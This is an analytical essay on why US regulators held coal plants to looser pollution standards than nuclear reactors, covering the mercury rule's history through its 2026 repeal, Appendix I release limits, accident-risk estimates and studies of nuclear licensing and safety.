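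Percival (1997), who teaches environmental law at the University of Maryland, makes a more general defence in *Responding to Environmental Risk*. He was answering critics, including Huber, who thought regulators wasted money on small risks that frightened the public. He replied that officials often underestimate risks and overestimate the cost of controls. Before Congress limited sulphur dioxide in 1990, for example, industry predicted that each ton removed would cost $1,000 to $1,500, but permits to emit a ton later sold for about $100. His other examples, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, are also cases where the alarm was justified, and a list of false alarms could support the opposite conclusion.

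### How coal escaped

Until about 1970, Americans dealt with pollution mainly through lawsuits, which required proof that a particular polluter had caused a particular injury. Lawsuits worked when the damage was obvious. In 1907 the Supreme Court sided with Georgia against a copper smelter just across the Tennessee border, whose fumes had visibly ruined the surrounding land. Percival points out that the few early federal safety laws also dealt with harm anyone could see, such as exploding steamship boilers and the white phosphorus that destroyed match workers' jaws. Coal smoke was visible, but the deaths it caused were scattered over hundreds of miles and looked like ordinary heart and lung disease.

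Evidence on the harm from particle pollution came late. In 1978 Sagan and Afifi still saw no good evidence that particles did harm on their own. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard reported on a study of about 8,000 adults in six American cities, in which death rates were 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA set its first limit on fine particles in the air in 1997, more than twenty years after the NRC set its guides for reactor emissions.

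Courts also made it hard for agencies to act on incomplete evidence. EPA first limited lead in petrol fifty years after companies began adding it, and a panel of judges struck down the limit because EPA hadn't proved that the lead had caused specific harm. The full court reversed that decision 5 to 4 in 1976. In 1991 another court threw out a ban on asbestos that EPA had spent ten years preparing. Percival describes much the same obstacles to standard setting as Huber did, but wanted agencies to be able to act sooner against old products, while Huber wanted new products to face an easier test.

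In 1989 EPA declined to limit coal's radioactive emissions. The next year Congress told EPA to limit toxic air pollutants from a long list of industries, but it treated power plants separately. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) explains that EPA had to study the problem first and regulate power plants only if it found that "appropriate and necessary". EPA made that finding in December 2000. The Bush administration withdrew it and adopted a mercury trading scheme, which a federal court struck down in 2008, so no federal limit on these pollutants from power plants took effect until the next decade.

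The oldest plants were also exempt from the limits on new plants unless their owners made changes that significantly increased pollution. Owners and the EPA spent decades in court over which changes counted as routine maintenance.

### The mercury rule of 2012

The EPA issued the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards (MATS) in February 2012 and gave plants until spring 2016 to comply. The rule limits mercury, acid gases and metals such as arsenic and nickel. It limits the metals indirectly, by capping emissions of the particles that carry them. For existing coal plants the cap was 0.03 pounds per million Btu, the same limit that already applied to plants whose construction began after September 1978.

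The EPA expected the rule to cost $9.6 billion a year and bring benefits worth $37 billion to $90 billion. Reducing mercury accounted for only $4 million to $6 million of those benefits. Nearly all the rest came from reducing fine particles, because equipment that removes acid gases and metals also removes soot and sulphur dioxide. The total expected benefits were four to nine times the cost, but the cost was at least 1,600 times the benefits from mercury alone.

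The mercury figure was so small partly because EPA had put a dollar value on very little of the harm. Mercury builds up in fish and damages the brains of unborn children, but EPA had counted only the harm from freshwater fish that people caught for recreation. Its science advisers later told it to include all fish, according to a timeline kept by Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP).

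In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate. The Court did not decide whether the particle benefits counted. The rule stayed in force while EPA's position changed with each administration. EPA found the rule justified in 2016. In 2020, it found the opposite by comparing costs mainly with the benefits of reducing the targeted pollutants, as Greenberg Traurig's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* recounts. EPA reversed itself again in 2023.

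The legal argument for excluding the particle benefits is reasonable. Congress gave EPA a separate procedure for fine particles, with its own limits and safeguards, and EPA could use a mercury rule to get around it. But that argument is about which law EPA should use. Judging whether the equipment is worth buying requires counting everyone it saves, just as the $9.6 billion cost includes everything the owners spend.

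By 2018 the utilities themselves wanted to keep the rule. The Edison Electric Institute, their trade association, told EPA that every covered plant had already complied. Others in the industry wrote that a reversal might prevent companies from recovering what they had spent to comply. Their support shows that repeal would have saved them little by then, but it is poor evidence that the rule had been worth its cost.

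Mercury emissions from coal plants were 90 percent lower in 2021 than before the rule, and emissions of the other metals have fallen by more than 81 percent, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Some of that decline came from plants closing as natural gas became cheaper.

### Tightening, exemptions and repeal

In May 2024 the Biden administration cut the particle cap to 0.010 pounds, made plants that burn lignite (a soft, low-grade coal) meet the same mercury limit as other coal plants, and required all plants to monitor their particle emissions continuously. EPA's reason was that controls had improved and most plants were already doing better than the 2012 rule required. It had reviewed the remaining risk from toxic metals and accepted that the 2012 rule already gave an "ample margin of safety".

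The new limits were due to take effect in July 2027. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant if the necessary technology is not available and the exemption serves national security. In March 2025 EPA gave companies a week to apply for exemptions by email. On 8 April President Trump exempted 68 coal-fired units for two years, by the count of Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, and he added six more in July.

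Environmental groups sued. Air Alliance Houston's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration of Order Granting Abeyance* (2025) says the exemptions cover nearly a third of the country's coal plants and rejects as false the claim that the needed technology did not exist. EPA had found that 93 percent of the industry already met the new particle limit, which makes that claim hard to believe, at least for particles. The government replied in *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump* (2025) that EPA had twice found the public adequately protected without the new limits. That is a fair answer to the charge that delay would hurt people, but it does not address whether the technology existed.

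Opponents also point to rising pollution. Common Dreams' *Coalition Sues Trump EPA for Torching Air Pollution Standards* (2026) cites an analysis that found sulphur dioxide emissions from coal plants rose 18 percent in 2025. They rose almost twice as fast at exempted plants as at the others. The exemptions can't have caused the increase directly, because they waived limits that didn't apply until 2027. More likely, plants burned more coal or ran their scrubbers less.

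EPA repealed the 2024 changes in February 2026. It reasoned that when the remaining cancer risk is below 1 in a million, a tighter limit is "necessary" only if it is cheap. It had estimated the highest cancer risk from non-mercury metals at any coal plant at 0.3 in a million. The NRC's proposed constraint of 25 millirem a year on radioactive releases would allow a risk nearly 3,000 times as high. Coal plants look very safe by this measure, which leaves out deaths from fine particles.

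The repeal took effect on 27 April, and EPA now enforces only the 2012 limits on coal plants. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington on 30 March, and Illinois and 16 other states followed a day later. The groups also asked EPA to reconsider, and in May they asked the court to wait six months for EPA's answer. EPA opposed the delay. No ruling had been reported by early October 2026.

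Two other rules may affect the death toll more. The same court has upheld EPA's 2024 limit on fine particles in outdoor air, although EPA had asked it to strike the limit down, according to Harvard EELP's *Clean Air*. In September 2026 EPA repealed most of its 2024 limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, including all those on existing coal plants. The repeal takes effect on 16 November, according to National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026).

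### What the benefit-cost tests find

The official estimates for the mercury rule give different answers for different years.

| Decision | Cost or saving | Benefits or harms in money | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 rule | Costs $9.6 billion a year | Benefits of $37–90 billion a year, nearly all from fewer particles | Most harm from mercury and other metals |
| 2024 tightening | Costs $790 million over 2028–37 | Benefits of $260 million for health and $130 million for climate | All harm from mercury and other metals |
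| 2026 repeal | Saves $670 million over 2028–37 | None estimated | All harm to health and climate |

EPA expected the 2012 rule to prevent 4,200 to 11,000 deaths a year, at a cost of about $0.9 million to $2.3 million per death. That is well below the limit implied by the NRC's proposed value for radiation protection, which is up to about $10 million to avoid one cancer death. If regulators had applied the NRC's figure to coal, they would have required the equipment needed to meet the rule and probably much more.

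Scrubbers pass by an even larger margin. Henneman and colleagues estimate that those at the Keystone plant in Pennsylvania cut deaths by about 560 a year. At $10 million per death avoided, that is worth $5.6 billion a year, while scrubbers for a large plant cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build. Most of the people saved were over 65, and some economists would value their remaining years at less than $10 million. Even at $1 million each, the scrubbers would pay for themselves within a few years.

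The case for the 2024 tightening is less clear. Its costs exceeded its monetised benefits by $400 million, so it was worthwhile only if cutting mercury by 900 to 1,000 pounds a year, along with several tons of other metals, was worth at least that much over the decade. EPA (2024) said it lacked the data to put a monetary value on those cuts.

In its 2026 analysis of repealing the 2024 rule, EPA put no dollar value on health effects, citing uncertainty. It acknowledged that fine particles harm health and expected mercury emissions to be 23 percent higher in both 2030 and 2035 than if the rule stayed. Opponents call the omission a serious error. It was also odd, because EPA's own earlier figures would probably have supported the repeal. The $670 million saving is larger than the $390 million in benefits EPA had calculated for the 2024 rule.

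The case that coal was regulated too little is very strong for the decades before 2012 and much weaker for the last round of limits on toxic metals. These tests don't show whether the rules for reactors were right.

### The defence of cheap power

Coal's defenders reply that people also need affordable, reliable electricity. A poor family may go without heating or air conditioning when prices rise, and a blackout can kill people. EPA (2026) called the repealed limits "costly restrictions on baseload power generation" (power from plants that can run around the clock) and cited growing demand for electricity as a reason not to add to the industry's costs.

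The repeal saves too little money to support this argument. EPA estimates the saving at about $78 million a year. Spread over the 770 terawatt-hours that American coal plants generated in 2020, that is a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, or about $1 a year for a household that used only coal power. The 2012 rule cost much more, at $9.6 billion a year, but that was still only about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour when spread over all American electricity, or roughly $25 a year per household.

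The argument about reliability is stronger where a rule would close a plant that the grid needs, but loosening the rules in general is a clumsy way to deal with those specific cases. In September 2026 a federal court struck down an Energy Department order that had kept a Michigan coal plant available. The court held that the department's emergency powers are for immediate shortages and don't let it override the long-term plans of states and regions, as National Law Review's *What We Are Reading* (2026) reports.

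Coal power was also cheap partly because its price left out much of the harm it did to other people. In the early 2000s, American coal power caused roughly 22 deaths per terawatt-hour. If each death is valued at $10 million, the harm comes to 22 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than twice what households then paid for electricity. At the 2020 death rate, it is about 2 cents. The same calculation for nuclear power, using the highest estimate of deaths from Chernobyl, gives 0.6 cents.

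People who think reactors were overregulated add that the nuclear plants coal displaced would have been cheap too. Uranium fuel costs little, so most of the price of nuclear power is the cost of building the plant, which stricter rules and longer delays increase. Comparing the price of loosely regulated coal with that of strictly regulated nuclear power therefore overstates coal's advantage. But this argument is also a problem for anyone who thinks the nuclear rules were about right, because if those rules made reactors much more expensive, holding coal to the same standard would have made most of the country's electricity more expensive as well.

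## Newness or catastrophe: which explanation fits the record

Comparing coal with nuclear power can't show by itself why the rules differed. Nuclear power was newer and could also have a much worse accident, so fear of catastrophe and Huber's new-risk bias both predict stricter rules for it. A better test would compare an old technology that can kill thousands of people at once with a new one that can't.

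### Dams, food additives, coal and reactors

Large dams are an old technology and can fail catastrophically. The worst failure happened in Henan, China, on the night of 7 August 1975, when floodwater from Typhoon Nina overtopped and broke the Banqiao dam. Dozens of smaller dams also broke. The Economic Observer's *The Forgotten Legacy of the Banqiao Dam Collapse* describes the storm as the worst ever recorded in the region. Banqiao dated from 1951. Bowdoin College's *Banqiao Dam Failure* reports that its builders used a new Soviet-supervised design, "the iron dam", and assumed that no flood could break it. The storm had cut the telephone line, and people downstream took the silence to mean that the dam was holding. Estimates of the death toll run from 26,000 to 240,000. Our World in Data uses 171,000, which is nearly three times the highest estimate of deaths from Chernobyl.

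The Banqiao dam failure can't have influenced American rules in the 1970s, because the Chinese government suppressed the news. According to Bowdoin College's *Human Rights Watch Asia Report*, readers outside China first learned of it two decades later, from a Human Rights Watch report on the Three Gorges Dam.

The United States had its own dam disasters, and its dam safety laws usually followed them. California began supervising dams in 1929, a year after the St. Francis dam broke and killed more than 400 people, but many other states did little. In February 1972 a coal company's waste dam gave way at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, and killed 125 people. Within six months Congress told the Army Corps of Engineers to inspect the country's dams, but it provided no money for inspections until after another dam failed in Georgia in 1977, killing 39 people. The Corps then examined nearly 9,000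 private and state dams that could kill people if they failed, and judged about a third of them unsafe.

New food additives are the opposite case, because they face strict rules even though none could suddenly destroy a town. As Huber noted, the FDA screens them but exempts many familiar ingredients. The 1958 law that created this system also barred the FDA from approving any additive that caused cancer in animals, however small the risk. When the FDA tried to ban saccharin in 1977, after Americans had used it for most of a century, Congress blocked it.

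| Hazard | Features | Prediction from new-risk bias | Prediction from fear of catastrophe | American law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dams | Old, catastrophic | Loose | Strict | Mostly loose until the failures of the 1970s |
| New food additives | New, not catastrophic | Strict | Loose | Strict |
| Coal plants | Old, not catastrophic | Loose | Loose | Loose |
| Reactors | New, catastrophic | Strict | Strict | Strict |

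Only the first two rows can separate the explanations, and new-risk bias fits both better. But both rows have weaknesses. The federal government built many of the largest dams itself, so no outside agency licensed them, and that may explain the loose rules for dams better than the technology's age does. An additive that 200 million people eat could cause thousands of cancers before anyone noticed, and a cautious official might count that as a catastrophe.

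The idea that lawmakers overlook deaths nobody can trace helps to explain the loose rules on coal, but it fits the cases in both rows poorly. The law on food additives was strict, even though a cancer from an additive is as hard to trace as a death from coal smoke. Most states regulated dams loosely, although the cause was obvious when a broken dam killed the people below it.

Buffalo Creek does show that sudden disasters get attention. Congress responded within months after 125 people died in one morning. Henneman and colleagues estimate that pollution from coal plants killed about that many Americans every day in the early 2000s.

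### How the limits on routine releases fell a hundredfold

The limits on routine releases from reactors became much stricter after more than a decade of commercial operation. Newness doesn't explain this, since regulators should have relaxed, or at least stopped tightening, as they gained experience. Fear of meltdowns doesn't explain it either, since these limits don't prevent meltdowns. The tightening resulted from a public dispute about low doses of radiation.

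At the end of the 1960s the AEC allowed a dose of 500 millirem a year at the plant boundary. According to the NRC's short official history, plants in 1968 typically released less than 3 percent of the permitted radioactivity in liquids and less than 1 percent in gases. In May 1969 Minnesota told a utility to limit releases from a plant it was building to about 3 percent of what the AEC allowed.

The same year, a physicist named Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout from nuclear tests had killed 375,000 American infants. He assumed that infant deaths should have kept falling as fast as they had between 1935 and 1950, and blamed fallout for the deaths above that trend. *Esquire* published the claim as "The Death of All Children". *Containing the Atom*, a history by J. Samuel Walker that the NRC sponsored, reports that other scientists received the claim poorly. Patricia Lindop and Joseph Rotblat,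 two British critics of the nuclear establishment, extended the trend backwards and found it implied that every American baby would have died less than a century earlier.

Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist at the AEC-funded Livermore laboratory, also reviewed the claim. He concluded that Sternglass had exaggerated at least a hundredfold, but his own estimate was still as many as 4,000 infant deaths and 8,000 fetal deaths. John Totter, an AEC official, thought Tamplin's estimates were also wrong and urged him to publish them separately in a technical journal, but Tamplin refused.

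By the autumn, Tamplin and his superior, John Gofman, had moved on to nuclear power. They calculated that if every American received the permitted average dose of 170 millirem a year, it would cause 17,000 extra cancers annually, a figure they later raised to 32,000. They acknowledged that nobody was receiving anything like that dose from nuclear power. They first wanted the limit cut by a factor of ten, and later wanted no releases.

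The AEC replied that the two men had extrapolated from much higher doses, and that the whole country could not possibly receive a dose meant for people at a plant's fence. The first objection looks weak today. If 200 million people each received 0.17 rem a year, their collective dose would be 34 million man-rem a year. At the NRC's current assumption of 5 deaths per 10,000 man-rem, that dose would cause 17,000 deaths a year, the same as Gofman and Tamplin's original figure for cancer cases.

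The second objection was much stronger. The reactors that McBride and colleagues modelled each gave the surrounding population about 13 man-rem a year, so a hundred of them would cause less than one death a year. Gofman and Tamplin had shown that it would be dangerous for plants to expose people to as much radiation as the limit allowed, but the plants were exposing them to only a tiny fraction of that amount.

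In June 1971 the AEC proposed design objectives that would cut the permitted releases by a factor of about 100. According to the NRC, the AEC wanted to add some protection, reassure the public and "undercut the appeal of its critics". Industry and many radiation specialists protested, while critics doubted that the AEC would enforce the new levels. In its notice, the AEC argued that experience had shown the levels to be practical. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee recommended basing the limits on an analysis of costs and benefits. The NRC issued the final version as Appendix I in 1975, with its guide of $1,000 per man-rem.

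Taylor (1980) blamed the dispute on a cooperative press and a few congressional committees "more interested in headlines than facts". He had long led the national council whose advice the AEC followed, so he was defending his own work. But he seems to have been partly right, because the AEC tightened its limits to win back trust as well as to protect people. It could also do so easily, because most plants had little to change.

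### Why other nuclear rules tightened as the industry aged

Supporters of the newness explanation can reply that the reactors of 1970 were new in an important way, because they were much larger than the early commercial plants and engineers could learn only a limited amount about them from the older ones. This is a fair point about accidents, but it doesn't explain stricter limits on routine releases, which plants had been measuring for years.

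The AEC also had specific reasons to worry about accidents. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the model, without reaching the core. The tests showed that the AEC's methods of prediction were unreliable. They did not prove that a real system would fail, because a real core was 144 inches long and the model differed from it in other ways.

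The AEC first tried to keep the results quiet, even from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could produce, which forced some plants to run at lower power. Public hearings on the rules took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. As the catastrophe explanation predicts, regulators here tightened a rule because they had learned that a safeguard against catastrophe might not work.

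The response to Fukushima is even better evidence, because nuclear power was no longer new in 2011. *Nuclear Power, Risk, and Retroactivity* (Hammond, 2015) describes the technology as relatively unchanged since its first use. An NRC task force found that American reactors posed no imminent risk, but the agency still ordered changes to the licences of existing plants.

Some of the tightening of nuclear rules in the 1970s was part of a broader trend, since EPA also tightened its limits on new coal plants that decade. A general rise in concern about pollution would explain why both sets of rules became stricter at about the same time, but not why the nuclear rules started out so much stricter.

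The dispute over waste heat is a more direct comparison, because coal and nuclear plants both discharge warm water that can harm fish. Nuclear plants discharge more of it because they turn a smaller share of their heat into electricity. In January 1969 *Sports Illustrated* accused the AEC of letting nuclear plants kill fish with waste heat. The AEC would accept rules on waste heat only if they also covered fossil-fuelled plants, and in 1970 Congress passed a law that covered most plants of both kinds.

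However, opponents of a nuclear plant could delay it by challenging its licence, an option that opponents of a coal plant usually lacked. In June 1970 a group asked the AEC's licensing board to refuse a licence to the Palisades plant in Michigan, which the Consumers Power Company had nearly finished. The company resisted for nine months while the plant stood idle. In March 1971 it agreed to build cooling towers and to release almost no radioactive liquid, and the group dropped its challenge. NRC-sponsored research found that utilities in other disputes also decided that a cooling system cost less than a long delay.

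That July, a federal court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the AEC had to consider all the environmental effects of a reactor before licensing it. Most coal plants did not need a comparable federal licence, so the ruling affected them much less.

Huber's account of screening fits these cases well, even though nuclear power was no longer very new. Congress had required licences for reactors in 1954, when hardly anyone had built one. The requirement remained as the industry grew, and by 1970 opponents had learned to use it. Newness therefore helps explain why reactors needed a licence, while fear of catastrophe explains many of its conditions. Public alarm about radiation and distrust of the AEC better explain Appendix I.

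### What people said they feared

In a 1987 article in *Science*, Paul Slovic summarised surveys that asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many qualities. The ratings fell into two main groups. The first, which Slovic called "dread", covers hazards people see as catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable, unfair or imposed on them. The second, "unknown", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to do harm.

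These groups roughly match the two explanations, and nuclear power scored high on both. Hammond notes that nuclear waste and uranium mining did too, while bicycles and trampolines scored low. In one of the surveys, college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the most dangerous of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose rankings followed expected deaths more closely, ranked it 20th.

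Slovic found that people's desire for strict regulation of a hazard depended mainly on its score for dread. That favours the catastrophe explanation, but only as an account of what the public wanted. The dread score also reflects unfairness and lack of control, so a high score doesn't show that people were thinking about meltdowns.

A bigger problem is that Slovic's team did its main surveys in the second half of the 1970s, after the AEC and NRC had written most of the rules. Fear of reactors may have made people want strict rules, or the strict rules may have caused some of the fear, as Huber suggested. Opinion data from before the rules would help, but Walker found no published polls on nuclear power's environmental effects from the late 1960s or early 1970s. By 1975, several years after most of the publicity about warm water from nuclear plants had ended, 47 percent of the public considered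 it a major problem.

Surveys also don't show how an opinion became a rule. The AEC's records and the Palisades settlement are better evidence of that, because they show what officials and companies were responding to.

### The price of avoiding a man-rem

Appendix I's guide of $1,000 per man-rem lets us compare the cost of nuclear rules with that of other rules. The NRC's current risk figure is 5 deaths per 10,000 man-rem, or one per 2,000, so the guide required a plant to spend up to $2 million per death avoided. The industry's 1981 conversion gave $10 million because it assumed that radiation was only a fifth as deadly. The NRC's figure is the better basis, and it makes the guide look less extravagant.

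Two million dollars in 1975 is worth roughly $12 million today, close to the values federal agencies now assign to a life, but it was very high for its time. In 1972 the federal road safety agency put the cost of a traffic death at about $200,000.

In 1995 Tammy Tengs and colleagues reviewed more than 500 published estimates of what other safety measures cost and found a median of $42,000 per year of life saved. The median was $78,000 for rules from the road safety agency and $7.6 million for rules from EPA. If a cancer caused by radiation shortens the victim's life by 15 years, the Appendix I guide comes to about $360,000 per year of life in the same dollars, far more than a typical road safety rule but much less than EPA's typical rule on toxic substances.

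The rules on coal pollution cost much less per death avoided. EPA expected the 2012 mercury rule to cost $0.9 million to $2.3 million per death avoided, or roughly $230,000 to $600,000 in 1975 money. In 1975, then, the NRC required reactor owners to pay three to nine times as much to prevent a death as coal plant owners would pay under a rule issued 37 years later.

Gotchy estimated that a large coal plant and its fuel supply killed 15 to 120 people a year. If the 1975 guide had applied to coal, preventing those deaths would have been worth $30 million to $240 million a year for every plant, at $2 million per death. That is about 0.4 to 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with the roughly 3.5 cents that the average household paid in 1975.

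The spending guide can't have added much to the price of a reactor. A plant that exposed the surrounding population to 13 man-rem a year would have had to spend at most $13,000 a year, even on equipment that eliminated the whole dose. The limits on individual dose could cost more, since a plant had to meet them before the $1,000 test applied. The guide is still evidence that regulators valued the two kinds of death very differently, even where no meltdown was involved.

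### How deadly accidents would have to be

The possibility of a meltdown could still justify strict accident rules if accidents were bad enough to make nuclear power as deadly as coal. To find out how bad that is, divide the deaths from a coal plant in a year by the yearly chance of a reactor accident:

Deaths per accident needed to match coal = (coal deaths per terawatt-hour × terawatt-hours per year) ÷ accidents per reactor per year.

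A one-gigawatt plant running 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. At the European rate of 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, a coal plant of that size kills about 194 people a year. If a reactor of the same size has one serious accident every 10,000 years, each accident would have to kill about 1.9 million people to match the coal plant's average death toll. If coal killed only 1 person per terawatt-hour, each accident would have to kill about 79,000.

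The NRC's benchmark for core damage is one in 10,000, and official estimates of accident rates have often been too low. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) instead based their estimates on 174 actual accidents at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014. They estimated the cost of each accident, counting evacuation, clean-up and lost property and adding $6 million for each death, and then estimated how often losses of different sizes would occur with 388 reactors running.

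Wheatley and colleagues' best-known result is a 50 percent chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. If the yearly risk is constant, the average interval between such accidents is about 1.44 times as long, or 72 years, and they give it as 75. For 388 reactors, a 75-year average means one such accident in about 29,000 reactor-years.

In a later summary posted in 2023, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, the same researchers used 216 events and lengthened the 50 percent period to between 60 and 150 years. The lower figure rests on moderately conservative assumptions and the higher on optimistic ones, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*.

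The table repeats the calculation with each estimate. It also includes the historical record, in which Chernobyl and Fukushima were the two largest accidents in about 14,400 reactor-years of operation.

| Accident rate | Reactor-years per accident | Deaths per accident to match coal at 24.6 per TWh | Deaths to match coal at 1 per TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC benchmark for core damage | 10,000 | 1.9 million | 79,000 |
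| Two accidents in 14,400 reactor-years | 7,200 | 1.4 million | 57,000 |
| Three Mile Island or costlier (2015) | 5,800 | 1.1 million | 46,000 |
| Chernobyl or costlier (2015) | 15,500 | 3.0 million | 123,000 |
| Fukushima or costlier (2015) | 29,100 | 5.7 million | 230,000 |
| Fukushima or costlier (later summary) | 34,000–84,000 | 6.5–16 million | 265,000–660,000 |

The highest estimate for Chernobyl is 60,000 deaths, and the worst case in the Reactor Safety Study was about 48,000, including delayed cancers. At the most pessimistic accident rate in the table, accidents would have to be nearly 20 times as deadly as either for nuclear power to be as deadly as European coal. Even that rate is too high, because it counts any accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island, which cost $2.8 billion and killed nobody.

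The possibility of accidents matters much more when the alternative is very clean coal. If coal caused 1 death per terawatt-hour, half the American rate in 2020, accidents as deadly as the highest estimate for Chernobyl would make nuclear power at least as deadly as coal at two of these rates. But American coal was much deadlier than that when regulators wrote the reactor rules.

Wheatley and colleagues found a more serious problem with averages. In their data from after 1980, an accident ten times as costly as another is only about three and a half times as rare. With such a distribution, the average loss is infinite unless there is a limit to how costly an accident can be. The costliest accidents account for most of the damage, with Fukushima alone making up nearly 60 percent of the total in their records, so a few decades of experience may be a poor guide to the long-run average. The researchers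 also warn of "tremendous estimation uncertainty" in their results.

They calculated the average yearly loss under different caps on the worst possible accident, including the cost of evacuated towns and ruined land, which the death counts leave out. Reactors worldwide generate about 2,400 terawatt-hours a year. If no accident can be worse than Fukushima, the expected loss is $1.5 billion a year, or about $0.6 million per terawatt-hour. If the worst possible accident is 100 times as costly as Fukushima, the expected loss is about $8.5 million per terawatt-hour. If each death counts as $6 million, coal does $148 million of harm per terawatt-hour at the European death rate and $12 million at the American rate for 2020.

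Those figures may understate the harm from the worst accidents. Wheatley and colleagues put the cost of Chernobyl at $32 billion, but 60,000 deaths at $6 million each would come to $360 billion. That total would be about twice the cost of Fukushima and still well within the higher caps. The researchers caution against concluding that nuclear power is riskier than coal, and describe the attention paid to nuclear risks after Fukushima as "quasi-hysteric".

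Both versions of the calculation leave out sabotage, war, the spread of nuclear weapons and coal's damage to the climate. Past accident rates may also be a poor guide to future ones. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (2022) attributes 95 percent of the risk to causes outside the plant, and estimates that designing for those causes could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one in 300 years.

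The most important omission is that nearly all of these rates come from strictly regulated reactors. Without containment buildings and backup cooling, accidents would probably have been more frequent and more deadly. In the 1960s, the AEC's contractor could show only that major accidents would happen at most once every 500 reactor-years on average. At that rate, each accident would have to kill about 97,000 people for nuclear power to match European coal's death rate, but only about 4,000 to match a coal death rate of 1 per terawatt-hour.

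## Whether strict nuclear rules saved lives or cost them

Strict rules may be the reason serious reactor accidents have been rare. If so, nuclear power's low death rate is not evidence that the rules went too far. But strict rules can also cause deaths if they make reactors so expensive that utilities burn coal instead. Whether the rules saved lives overall depends on how much safer they made reactors and how much extra coal people burned because of them.

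### Longer reviews and fewer incidents

American regulators began examining reactors much more closely around 1970. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) tested whether the extra scrutiny made plants safer. An operating licence took 21 months on average before the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971, and 82 months for applications filed after it.

Benson measured safety by the number of event reports that plants filed with the NRC. A plant has to file one when, for example, a safety system fails or the reactor shuts down unexpectedly. The NRC has applied the same reporting rules to every plant since 1984, so Benson used monthly counts for 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020. He compared reactors operating in the same year and adjusted for their age, size, builders' experience and state politics.

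Reactors whose operating licences took 1 percent longer filed about 0.4 percent fewer reports. At that rate, a review twice as long is associated with 24 percent fewer reports, and the rise from 21 to 82 months is associated with 42 percent fewer.

Benson does not claim that the longer reviews caused the improvement, and most of the reported events were minor. A long review was also not always thorough, because NRC staff reviewed the application while the utility finished the plant, and a utility short of money could prolong the review by building slowly. However, the estimate hardly changed when Benson adjusted for construction cost and time.

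Other kinds of scrutiny had no visible effect on safety. Reactors whose construction permits took longer had about as many incidents as other reactors, and so did reactors whose licensing cases drew many documents from state governments. Operating licence reviews were about 9 percent longer when states were heavily involved. Benson doubts that this involvement made plants safer, because the states' main objection was often that people could not evacuate the area.

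Opponents also used hearings to raise safety concerns. Benson describes a 1979 study by Linda Cohen, who found that objections about accidents added about 11 months to the review of a construction permit, while procedural objections added no measurable delay. She concluded that reviews were slow mainly because NRC staff were unsure whether the reactors were safe.

Benson's method can't measure the effect of rules that applied to every reactor, such as the emergency cooling rules of the 1970s, and those rules probably mattered most. The method compares one plant with another, so it would show no difference if a rule made all plants equally safer.

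### Plant performance after Three Mile Island

Wellock's history *Safe Enough?* (2021) describes how regulators learned to target their rules better. Its main subject is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the method of event trees and fault trees that Rasmussen's team used in the Reactor Safety Study.

The AEC's strict rules had focused on the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with a routine maintenance error. A relief valve then stuck open, a misleading indicator made it appear closed, and the operators cut back the cooling water that the core needed. The same valve fault had occurred at other plants, but nobody had alerted these operators. The containment building held in most of the radioactive material, and the accident had negligible effects on health.

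After the accident, the NRC added requirements for operator training and evacuation plans. Over the next two decades, it used PRA to direct maintenance and inspections towards the equipment most important to safety. Sudden reactor shutdowns fell by about 75 percent. In the early 1980s the average plant produced 55 percent of the electricity it could have produced at constant full power, and by the early 2000s it produced close to 90 percent.

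Benson's data show a similar improvement. The typical reactor filed 97 percent fewer event reports in 2020 than in 1984, and newer reactors were no safer than older ones. Most of the gain therefore came after the plants opened, from better equipment and operation.

Regulation was only one cause. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so owners had their own reasons to prevent breakdowns. Benson found about a sixth fewer reports at plants that regulated utilities had transferred to companies selling power in competitive markets. The industry also set up its own inspection body after Three Mile Island.

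PRA could also make regulators too relaxed. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking coolant had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel liner three-eighths of an inch thick held back the pressure. The plant's owner had used a risk estimate to argue for delaying the inspection. The NRC had accepted a delay that it estimated would add 1 in 200,000 to the chance of core damage. It later estimated that the chance of core damage while the hole existed was 6 in 1,000.

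### Weak oversight at Chernobyl

Chernobyl shows what can happen without strict regulation. At low power, its reactor became more reactive as its cooling water boiled, so a surge in power could cause a further surge. The control rods had graphite tips that could briefly increase the power as the rods entered the core. Soviet engineers had seen this happen at another plant in 1983, but had not fixed it or properly warned the operators. The reactor also had no Western-style containment building.

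In 1992 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the Chernobyl plant had fallen well short of the Soviet safety standards in force when it was designed. The Soviet regulator was too weak to enforce those standards against the ministries that built and ran reactors. Chernobyl is therefore good evidence for having an independent regulator that can refuse a licence.

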